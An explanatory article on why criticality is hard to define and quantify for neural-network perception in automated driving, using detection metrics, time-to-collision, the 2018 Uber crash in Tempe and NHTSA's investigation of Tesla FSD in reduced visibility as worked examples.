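# Why criticality is hard to define and quantify for deep-learning perception in automated driving

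## What "critical" means for a car that sees with neural networks

An automated vehicle steers and brakes according to a description of the road that software builds from camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). The sensors and this software form the perception stack, which relies heavily on neural networks. Proving by road driving alone that such a vehicle kills fewer people than human drivers do would take billions of kilometres, as Mori (2024) recounts in *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*. Engineers therefore also test selected scenarios, short sequences of traffic that they can repeat on a track or in simulation, and they want to focus on the critical ones. However, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) note in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that both researchers and industry use the word "critical" ambiguously.

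People can reasonably disagree about what is critical in a traffic scene because they are answering different questions. For example, the vehicle under test, which engineers call the ego vehicle, might be driving through a town at 50 km/h. A pedestrian on the pavement is walking towards the kerb, a car is parked in a bay 50 m ahead, and the low sun is shining into the front camera. Someone who studies traffic conflicts would probably call the pedestrian critical. The engineer responsible for the camera might choose the sun, although it is not a collision hazard. The parked car could also be critical, since a child could be standing behind it.

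### From sensor data to a path

In the usual modular design, which Mori calls sense-plan-act, a neural network turns camera pixels and lidar point clouds into boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", a position, a size, an orientation, often a speed, and a confidence score. Software discards the boxes that score below a set threshold. The rest form the object list, the common interface between perception and the planner, which is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Many systems also link the boxes from frame to frame and predict where each object will go. Because the planner works from the object list, if a pedestrian is missing from it, the planner computes a path as if that pedestrian were not there. In end-to-end designs, one network maps sensor data directly to a path, but most of the metrics discussed below require an object list.

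An engineer can read the rules of a conventional braking routine and work out where they fail, but nobody writes such rules for recognising pedestrians. Developers instead supply labelled examples and a loss function (the score that training tries to minimise), and the network's properties emerge from training. As a result, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), two networks can perform equally well on their loss functions and still have completely different hidden weaknesses. Retraining can therefore change the weaknesses even when the overall score stays the same, so a list of known failures from last year's network is an unreliable guide to this year's.

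Neural networks can also fail on images that people find easy. Changes that don't affect an image's meaning, such as different lighting or some sensor noise, can greatly change the output. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey and the network then detected a person. Even in a short video in which hardly anything changes, a network may detect an object in some frames and miss it in others.

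Their paper sorts the sources of such weaknesses into fourteen "safety concerns", revising a list of nine that Willers and colleagues published in 2020.

| Where the concern arises | Concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can specify the operating conditions in full detail; data cover them incompletely; the world changes over time |
| Data | Test data leak into development; labels are poor; data carry biases; development data differ from what the vehicle meets |
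| The network | Side effects of design choices in training; unreliable confidence scores; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and result diverge; metrics ignore safety; behaviour in rare cases remains unknown |

Other lists divide the problems differently. Sämann and colleagues name five missing properties (generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency), while Schwalbe and colleagues name four insufficiencies, among them instability and incorrect internal logic. The entry about metrics that ignore safety matters most for criticality, and the clearest example is the metric that nearly everybody uses.

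### Missed objects, phantoms and average precision

To score a detector, engineers compare its boxes with the ground truth, the annotated or simulated record of what was really there. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, count a box as a true positive (TP) if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre. A real object without a matching box is a missed object, or false negative (FN). A box too far from every real object is a phantom object, or false positive (FP). One badly placed box can thus produce both errors at once. From the counts come two ratios:

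precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, recall the share of existing objects that the detector reports. Both depend on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold usually brings more real objects and more phantoms. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off by stepping through the thresholds and weighting the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

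AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th threshold.

Suppose that ten cars are in view and that two detectors each find nine of them, with no false detections. Detector A misses the car in the parking bay 50 m away, while detector B misses a car that has stopped directly ahead. Both have a precision of 1 at every threshold and a recall that reaches 0.9, so both score 0.9. The formula doesn't include distance, speed or direction, so it penalizes a harmless miss as much as one that may end in a collision.

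AP also ignores whether a false detection is in the car's lane or in a field. If detector A reports a car that does not exist, with more confidence than any of its real detections, its score drops to about 0.71. If the false detection has the lowest confidence of all, the score stays at 0.9, because recall does not increase at that step. Benchmarks usually compute AP for each class and then average over the classes, so missing one of two pedestrians lowers the score more than missing one of ten cars, but only because the data contain fewer pedestrians. The average does not account for how easily pedestrians are hurt.

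Benchmarks filter objects before scoring. According to Mori, KITTI, a widely used set of recorded drives, leaves out objects that appear too small in the camera image, and nuScenes, another such set, applies a distance limit to each class. These filters remove some irrelevant objects, but all remaining objects of a class count equally. Mori also criticizes the datasets more broadly for not connecting detection results to accidents. Accident rates describe whole vehicles, and nobody can calculate one from an object list.

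### Four uses of one word

The oldest tradition treats criticality as a property of the traffic situation. Westhofen and colleagues define it as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) explains the same definition as, roughly, a function of how probable and how severe any accident would be, given the situation. A criticality metric expresses some aspect of this situation criticality as a number. The best known, time-to-collision, gives the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. Westhofen and colleagues treat every road user as a black box and leave metrics for perception components out of their review. The pedestrian's walk towards the kerb therefore raises the situation's criticality, but the glare counts only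 to the extent that it changes how somebody moves. How the ego vehicle's network interprets the glare is left out.

Perception engineers often ask a narrower question, which is what objects the vehicle has to see. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, define criticality as the need to perceive a specific object to avoid a safety-critical situation. By this definition, a pedestrian crossing in front of the car is critical, while a vehicle behind the car and driving the other way is not. Ceccarelli and Montecchi quantify object criticality with three weights: how far away the object is, how close it would come if it and the ego vehicle both kept their velocity, and how soon it would reach that point. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the total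 as a linear combination of the three. When Ceccarelli and Montecchi used such weights to rescore nine detectors on nuScenes, the detectors that led the ordinary ranking were no longer preferable in several settings. The definition of criticality can therefore change which detector a manufacturer buys. The new ranking is not necessarily right, because the weights are themselves a judgement about danger. Gamerdinger and colleagues report that there is no standard way to label objects as critical, chiefly because there is no standard definition of criticality.

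A car can sometimes fail to detect a critical object without causing harm. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) models a car approaching a stopped vehicle 117.5 m ahead at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car is set to brake at 1 m/s² and stop 5 m short of the vehicle, but it can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. Missed detections may interrupt the braking, and the car can make up for some of this by braking harder afterwards. In the model, interruptions that total less than about 1.97 seconds never cause a crash. If they total more than 3.57 seconds, the crash may fall into the most severe of the paper's injury classes. Timing also matters, since in one example two interruptions totaling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact.

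This is error criticality, a property of an error in a particular scenario. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception components, defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a condition on the driving scenario combined with a condition on the sequence of misperceptions. Phantom detections also have error criticality, because a phantom pedestrian at the kerb can make the car brake hard, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

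Czarnecki and Kuwajima also separate two easily confused kinds of circumstance, those that affect perception and those that affect the harm an error does. The colour of an obstacle can affect whether a camera-based network detects it, but does not affect whether a failure to brake does harm. Road friction affects the stopping distance but, in their example, not the camera image. The low sun in the street is like the colour, because it may cause an error but does not make the resulting collision worse.

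For an engineer with a simulator and a budget, a critical scenario is one worth running. Its test value is how much the engineer would learn from a run about the safety of the system under test. People often use danger as a proxy for test value. Westhofen and colleagues describe how engineers filter recordings of motorway traffic by time-to-collision to build catalogues of test scenarios, and they warn that such a catalogue is unlikely to contain every critical one. Engineers would also learn little from rerunning a dangerous scenario that the car has already passed ten thousand times, unless somebody has just retrained the network. Rarity is the other common proxy, although definitions of a "corner case" differ on whether it must be rare. Abrecht and colleagues point out that not every rare case is difficult for a network, even if it never came up in development.

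### How the pieces multiply

A simple product helps to keep these meanings apart. It is an explanatory device, and no one should rest a safety case on it:

expected harm = exposure × P(perception error | scenario, network) × P(collision | error, planner) × severity

The vertical bar means "given". Exposure is how often the vehicle will encounter the scenario, and severity is how much harm a collision would cause, expressed, for example, as the probability of serious injury. The last two factors describe how critical an error is. The sun affects the second factor, which a metric computed only from the positions and speeds of road users cannot capture.

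An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the car meets a stopped vehicle ahead once every 100 km, perception fails in one of 100,000 encounters, one failure in ten causes a collision, and one collision in a hundred causes a serious injury. This scenario then causes 1 serious injury per 10 billion km. Suppose the car also meets a pedestrian stepping out against low sun once every 10,000 km, perception fails in one of 1,000 encounters, half of those failures cause a collision, and 30% of the collisions cause a serious injury. This scenario is a hundred times rarer but causes 150 serious injuries over the same distance. If retraining the network reduces the pedestrian failure rate to one in a million encounters, that number falls to 0.15, and the stopped vehicle now causes more serious injuries than the pedestrian scenario, even though the traffic hasn't changed.

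An annex of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise from the limits of a system's design and performance rather than from faults, uses a product similar to the one above. It multiplies a rate of hazardous behaviour by factors for exposure, controllability and severity. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, raise three objections to it. First, the later factors should be conditional on all the earlier ones. Second, the same harm can come about in several ways, so the calculation needs a sum. Third, the standard takes some factors as known from field data, although they depend on the system. For example, a car designed to favour motorways will drive behind trucks more often. Their own version is an upper bound that sums over every known combination of triggering condition (the circumstance that sets off the failure),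 hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. All three objections also apply to the simple product above if it is read as more than one term of such a sum.

It also leaves out every crash in which perception worked. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a prediction module that rules out a plausible turn by another vehicle. Prediction and planning lack the kind of ground truth that perception has, so even counting their errors is difficult. Putze and colleagues give an example in which an error-free object list would not have helped: a plate of ice falls from a truck, and the car swerves, as its designers specified, into the path of a vehicle in the next lane.

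The product also doesn't determine how valuable a test is, because that depends on how uncertain each factor is as well as how large it is. Engineers may know the failure rate for stopped vehicles precisely after thousands of runs, but know only that the rate for pedestrians in low sun is between one in a million and one in a hundred. The next run should then probably test the pedestrian scenario, even if the best estimate of harm is higher for the stopped vehicle.

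## Time-to-collision and the 2018 crash in Tempe

Time-to-collision (TTC), which engineers use to filter motorway recordings for test scenarios, is easiest to calculate when one car follows another in the same lane. It is then the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap closes:

TTC = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

If a car at 20 m/s is 25 m behind a car at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 m every second, so TTC is 25 / 10 = 2.5 s. This calculation assumes that neither car changes speed.

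Westhofen and colleagues give a general definition that also covers other kinds of traffic. For two road users at time t, with predicted positions p₁ and p₂:

TTC(t) = the smallest s ≥ 0 at which p₁(t + s) and p₂(t + s) coincide, or ∞ if they never do

TTC depends on the motion model that predicts the positions. If the car ahead is braking at 2 m/s² and the model includes this, the gap becomes 25 − 10t − t² and TTC drops from 2.5 s to about 2.1 s.

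TTC is older than automated driving. Crashes at any one place are rare, so road-safety researchers began to study conflicts, situations in which road users come close to crashing. According to Westhofen and colleagues, General Motors popularised this approach in 1968, and Hayward, Hydén, Allen and others developed objective ways to identify and measure conflicts in the 1970s. They were analysing how people behave in traffic, and a threshold that suits people may not suit a machine. A TTC of 1 s leaves a human driver almost no time to react, while a computer might already be braking.

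TTC can miss danger even on a straight road. If a car follows 2 m behind another and both travel at 20 m/s, the TTC is infinite because the gap is not shrinking. Time headway, the time the car behind needs to reach the current position of the car ahead, is 0.1 s, and several countries fine drivers whose headway is too short. TTC is also a poor measure of how bad a crash would be. It is 2.5 s for the two cars in the earlier example, and also 2.5 s for a car that approaches a stationary queue at 30 m/s from 75 m away, although the second driver has to brake three times as hard.

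TTC describes a single moment, but a test scenario lasts for many, so engineers must also choose how to summarize it. They can take the lowest value, the total time that TTC spends below a threshold, or the time-integrated shortfall, which also accounts for how far TTC falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 s. In one recording TTC stays at 2.5 s for four seconds, and in another it falls to 0.5 s for half a second. The second recording is more critical by the lowest value, but the first is more critical by the other two methods, with 4 s against 0.5 s below the threshold and a shortfall of 2 s² against 1.25 s². Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet name a best method for all purposes.

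### Cars that cross without meeting

TTC is least reliable at crossings, where it can miss a collision even when every position and speed is exactly right. For example, two cars are approaching a crossroads at right angles, each at 10 m/s. One is 30 m from the point where their paths cross and the other is 31 m from it. The simplest motion model treats each car as a point moving at constant velocity. The first point reaches the crossing after 3.0 s and the second after 3.1 s, so they never coincide and TTC is infinite. Real cars are more than 4 m long, so these two would crash.

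Westhofen and colleagues trace this observation to a 1978 work by Allen and colleagues. The paths of two vehicles at an intersection probably cross, but their trajectories, which include timing, seldom meet exactly.

Giving both cars a length of 4.5 m and a width of 1.8 m solves part of the problem, because the model now predicts the crash. But if the second car starts 38 m away instead of 31 m, the rear of the first car leaves the area where their paths overlap about 0.17 s before the front of the second car enters it. The model then predicts no contact and TTC is infinite again, even though the cars would have touched if the first had been about 5% slower.

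The 0.17 s is a value of post-encroachment time, a metric Allen and colleagues proposed for such cases. It measures the time between one road user leaving a conflict area and the next one entering it. Researchers can calculate it only afterwards, but predictive versions estimate the exit and entry times in advance.

TTC can also jump abruptly. If one car changes heading by a degree or so, a predicted collision may become a predicted near miss, and TTC goes from 2 s to infinity although the danger has hardly changed. Westhofen and colleagues describe this jump for time-to-brake, the latest moment at which braking still prevents a crash. Time-to-brake depends on the same predicted collision.

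Worst time-to-collision uses a motion model that includes every trajectory each road user could physically take, and measures the time until the earliest crash that these trajectories allow. It catches dangerous crossings that plain TTC misses. However, two cars passing normally in opposite lanes could also crash within a second if one driver swerved. Westhofen and colleagues reject the metric for an intersection example because it doesn't separate harmless passing from close encounters well enough.

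### Choosing among 43 metrics

The practical problem is choosing among so many partial measures. The review by Westhofen and colleagues has 37 numbered entries, some covering several variants, and its worked example starts from 43 metrics. The simplest is the accident metric, which is 1 if an accident happened and 0 otherwise. Others measure jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) or estimate a collision probability from thousands of simulated futures.

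The review matches metrics to applications through eleven properties, including the type of road user, the type of scenario, the inputs a metric needs and the validity of its results. Engineers write down what their application requires for each relevant property and rank these requirements by importance. They then apply the requirements one at a time, discarding the metrics that fail. If no metric remains, they relax a requirement or look for more metrics.

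The worked example is a car turning left across oncoming traffic, one of the most common dangerous manoeuvres in city driving. Engineers want to simulate many versions of the turn and find the most critical ones for testing an automated vehicle. They first exclude three metrics designed around pedestrians or cyclists. Next they exclude TTC, the best-known criticality metric, and seven related metrics. With a simple motion model, these work only while the model predicts a collision, which it may not do for long enough. They also exclude the accident metric because a yes or no cannot rank scenarios. Fourteen metrics remain, including post-encroachment time, required acceleration and several collision probabilities.

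Two of the eleven properties describe how well a metric sorts scenarios at a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of truly critical situations that the metric identifies, which is recall applied to situations instead of objects. Specificity is the share of uncritical situations that the metric classifies as uncritical, TN / (TN + FP), where TN counts the true negatives. Someone filtering months of recordings wants high sensitivity and can tolerate false alarms, at least in a first pass. A planner that brakes whenever a metric crosses its threshold also needs high specificity.

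For city intersections, Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on TTC alone and recommend combining several metrics. Suppose a set of recordings contains 100 truly critical scenarios, of which TTC flags 40 and post-encroachment time flags 50, with 15 flagged by both. Engineers who keep every scenario that either metric flags will have 75 of the critical ones, a sensitivity of 0.75, but also the false alarms of both metrics. If they keep only the scenarios that both metrics flag, they remove many false alarms but retain only 15 critical scenarios.

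These calculations require somebody to know which scenarios are truly critical, and usually nobody does. Many of the review's ratings are matters of judgement. The review reports finding no evidence in the literature for many entries and calls for quantitative studies. Its online catalogue, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, warns users that a detailed analysis of their own application is mandatory. The method is probably much better at ruling metrics out than at showing that the remaining ones can be trusted.

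A bigger limitation for perception is that the review does not consider the internal workings of road users and assumes that each input to a metric is either available or not. Westhofen and colleagues do mention that a monitor inside a vehicle has only the information the vehicle's perception supplies, and they list measurement errors as a subject for future work. The fatal 2018 crash in Tempe shows how much can depend on the accuracy of that information.

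### Mill Avenue, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a Volvo XC90 SUV, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk at that point.

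The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 71 km/h. The system tracked her from then on, but its description of her kept changing.

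| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path |
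| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; fully in its path |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains how an object's classification affected its predicted path. The software generally assigned a goal to each object it had classified. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then predicted a path by combining the goal with the object's tracking history, the places where it had been before. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using that history. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

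After each new classification, the software therefore treated Herzberg as stationary, even though she was walking. If the label then stayed the same for a few tenths of a second, the software had enough history to predict movement again, but along the lane, where it expected vehicles and bicycles to go. It switched between these two wrong predictions for several seconds. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either, but if the software kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it could use their observed velocity to predict a path across the road. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider people crossing outside crosswalks.

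At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the SUV's lane. The software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds this plan no longer worked, and the system detected an emergency for the first time.

The system still did not brake hard. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake at its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. By then, braking could no longer prevent the collision with Herzberg,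 so the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and started a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit her at 63 km/h.

The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. The police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 m. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it would have needed about 27 m. So the crash may have been only just avoidable at that moment, and only with maximum braking that took effect instantly, whereas real brakes take some time to build up force.

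The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the perception errors, as the probable cause. She was visually distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The NTSB also faulted Uber for not managing the known limitations of its system, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react. The crash is still important for measuring criticality because the system detected Herzberg early but calculated no conflict for about four seconds.

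### The same moments, computed twice

The problem with crossings affects this case too. The damage to the SUV was slightly towards the passenger side, so Herzberg and the centre of the SUV's front were not at the same point on impact. A model that treats the SUV and Herzberg as points could therefore give an infinite TTC even with perfect data. If the model includes the SUV's real width, TTC is the distance to her crossing line divided by the SUV's speed, as long as she will be in front of the SUV when it arrives.

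The lane widths in the NTSB's report suggest that the pedestrian walked roughly 9 m in the last 5.6 seconds, or about 1.7 m/s. At that pace, arriving 0.2 seconds earlier or later would have changed her position by only about 35 cm, so she would still have been in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | TTC from true positions | TTC from the system's predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
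| 5.6 | about 107 m | 5.4 s | infinite |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 3.7 s | infinite |
| 1.2 | about 22 m | about 1.2 s | about 1.2 s for a stationary bicycle, longer for one moving away |

The first two distances come from the NTSB. For the third moment, the NTSB gives only speeds, and adding up the distance covered at those speeds gives about 22 m. TTC is a little shorter than the time that actually remained, partly because the SUV was slowing down for a right turn on its route. The NTSB lists predicted paths but no TTC values, so the values in the last column come from applying the definition of TTC to those paths.

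At 3.9 seconds before impact, the true TTC was 3.7 s, enough for moderate braking. TTC calculated from the system's own predictions was infinite, because they showed a vehicle staying in the next lane. At 1.5 seconds, the same output allowed two values. The distance was about 28 m, so TTC was 1.4 s if the SUV stayed in the middle of its lane, and infinite if it followed its plan to steer around a stationary object.

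A metric computed from perception output instead of ground truth inherits any perception errors. In the Tempe crash, an alarm triggered by time-to-collision (TTC) would therefore have been useless during the seconds when it was most needed. It would have worked 1.2 seconds before impact, by which point the planner had also detected the danger.

A monitor inside the vehicle can still be useful, depending on which part of the perception output it uses. Uber's system had a usable series of positions for Herzberg, but it lost her velocity because the software discarded this history each time her classification changed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes. A monitor that connected Herzberg's positions regardless of class could probably have calculated that she was walking across the road, and its TTC would have been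 finite several seconds before the crash. But such a monitor would still have failed if the sensors had not detected her at all.

Westhofen and colleagues suggest interval arithmetic for inaccurate inputs. The calculation uses a range of speeds instead of a single speed and produces a range of TTC values. This works well for a radar that is wrong by half a metre per second, but it is less helpful when the tracked object could be either a parked car or a person on foot. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the lidar could not determine a velocity for Herzberg. A range that allowed for all plausible movements would have included both a collision in about 5 seconds and no collision at all. The same would be true of many harmless unknown objects near a road, and a vehicle that braked for all of them would produce the false alarms that Uber was trying to prevent.

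Ordinary detection scores would not have exposed the problem clearly either, because they don't show that changing Herzberg's label erased the record of her movement. A benchmark that ignores class would count her as correctly detected from 5.6 seconds before impact onwards. One that scores each class separately would record a missed pedestrian and a false detection of a vehicle or bicycle in the same place.

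### What the true positions leave out

Engineers can calculate TTC without relying on the vehicle's own output. In recordings, people can label every pedestrian and correct every position afterwards, and in simulation the true state of the world is known from the start. TTC calculated from these data would be 5.4 s at the first detection and would fall steadily until the crash. Any reasonable threshold would identify the scene as critical, however the software classified Herzberg.

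The reply is correct, and it is a good reason to use ground truth whenever it is available. Ground truth solves the problem of measuring the danger, but it does not show whether a perception stack will fail in that situation. Two simulations from the investigation illustrate the difference.

The SUV's own collision-avoidance system switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated how it would have responded. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. However, Volvo's model assumed ideal sensor operation, so the result supports the braking logic but doesn't show whether the real camera and radar would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night.

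Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 m, predicted her path correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is the company's own result for a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians. The true TTC 4.5 seconds before the impact was the same for both versions, but the old one drove on and the new one, if Uber is right, would have braked. A metric calculated only from the true positions and speeds at that moment cannot distinguish between the two versions.

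Ground truth from recordings has another weakness for finding scenarios, because the recorded TTC depends on how the recorded vehicle was driven. During a test at the crash site, a police officer at the wheel could see a person standing in for Herzberg from 194 m away. A driver who noticed her at that distance could have slowed down early. Once the car was slow enough to arrive after she had left its lane, the predicted trajectories would no longer have met, and TTC would have become infinite. A filter for low TTC might then discard the recording, even though it contains the situation that Uber's software could not handle.

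Past crashes would not have helped either. The NTSB found no pedestrian injuries or deaths on that stretch of road in the previous ten years, so the accident metric for pedestrians would have been zero throughout. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. The software's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from crosswalks, although operators told investigators that they routinely met them while testing. Uber also trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that included jaywalkers.

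To find the weakness in advance, engineers would have had to vary factors that do not affect TTC. They could have kept the SUV's speed and the pedestrian's walking pace the same, and compared someone on a marked crosswalk with someone 100 m away from it, or someone walking alone with someone pushing a bicycle. Although the true TTC would be equal within each pair, the chance of a fatal error by Uber's software in March 2018 probably differed, and an engineer has to estimate that chance before deciding which of the two scenarios to test.

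## Crashes in sun glare, fog and dust under Tesla's driver assistance

Glare from a low sun may determine whether a car that relies on cameras brakes, even though it does not affect the true time-to-collision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating this problem in Tesla's cars since October 2024.

The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now sells as FSD (Supervised). Despite its name, FSD is driver assistance, and Tesla labels it a partial driving automation system, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat is responsible for watching the road and taking over when necessary. Tesla's customers therefore do the job that a trained employee had in Tempe.

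### Nine crashes and a late warning

NHTSA started with four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian in November 2023. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies that car as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that this means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety issue. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars are defective, but the analysis could become the basis for a recall, as Transport Topics notes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles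 and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

In 2024, NHTSA described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, it changed this to a failure of FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla developed this software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone.

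In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired its cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD again did not detect the impairment or gave an alert too late. In each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

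In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. An attentive driver can see fog without an alert, but not whether the software has lost track of the car in front.

### What reaches the camera

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and scattered daylight from elsewhere brightens the image. The contrast between the car and its background therefore falls with distance, roughly according to this formula:

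C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast without fog, d is the distance, and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. A common definition of visibility, V, is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3/V. If visibility is 100 m, a car 25 m away keeps 47% of its contrast and a car 50 m away keeps 22%.

If a detector needs 20% of the original contrast to recognise a car, it will find a stationary car in this fog at about 54 m. The Tesla, travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s², would need 39 m to stop, so automatic braking could still prevent the crash. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert would need another 37.5 m, about 77 m in total. An alert at the moment of detection would come too late for this driver, so the system would have to warn of the fog itself before any obstacle was visible. NHTSA therefore wants to know how long FSD takes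 to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

Dust also scatters light, but a cloud behind a truck can be uneven and can surround the car within a second or so, so the image may go from clear to useless almost immediately.

Sun glare can hide a car by adding scattered light to the image. Suppose a dark car has a pixel value of 20 and the road behind it has a value of 100. If sunlight scattered in the lens adds 900 to both, the values become 920 and 1,000, and the difference shrinks from 80% of the brighter value to 8%. If the sensor cannot record anything above 800, both pixels have a value of 800 and the edge of the car disappears. A shorter exposure can prevent this saturation, but it also reduces the light from the car, and the remaining 8% difference may be hard to distinguish from sensor noise.

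Engineers can measure the effect on a detector by adding increasing amounts of artificial fog or glare to labelled images and scoring the detector at each level. Average precision is a poor measure of danger here too, because fog hides the most distant cars first. The score may fall only a little, even though at motorway speed these may be the cars for which the vehicle has to start braking. The levels don't measure danger either, because the test's designer chooses how much fog to add at each one.

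### Confident on a bad image

The usual way of calculating a network's confidence does not ensure that confidence falls in proportion to the quality of the image. Suppose a network gives a region of the image a raw score of 4 for "car" and 0 for "background". The standard conversion, called softmax, turns these scores into a confidence of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰), or 98%, for "car". If fog halves the score for "car" to 2, the confidence is still 88%, well above a typical threshold.

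The confidence could even rise, because the network is trained to separate the classes in its examples. If few of those examples contain dense dust, training does little to lower the network's scores in dusty scenes.

A missed car is even harder to notice, because the object list has no entry for it and so no low score. A manufacturer therefore needs another sign of degradation, such as the output of a second classifier that evaluates the whole image.

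Such a classifier also makes errors. Suppose it checks 10,000 minutes of driving, of which 50 are degraded. It catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 minutes. More than two thirds of its alerts are then false, even though it classifies about 99% of the minutes correctly. Its developers could raise the threshold to cut false alerts to 10, but the classifier might then catch only 30 of the degraded minutes.

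NHTSA has asked Tesla for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, and for the thresholds, in two versions of the detection software. It has also asked for details of changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in missed detections. In 2024 an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers may be less likely to ignore alerts if fewer are intrusive, but a silent yellow message is also easier to overlook. The agency has asked for the studies behind the decision.

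### Tesla's answers, and what is missing from them

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which concerns a separate investigation of FSD. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* also reports that Tesla requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary. These instructions matter for deciding who is legally responsible, but they are less helpful for judging how dangerous glare is, because a driver's ability to compensate for a camera failure depends partly on knowing that the camera has failed.

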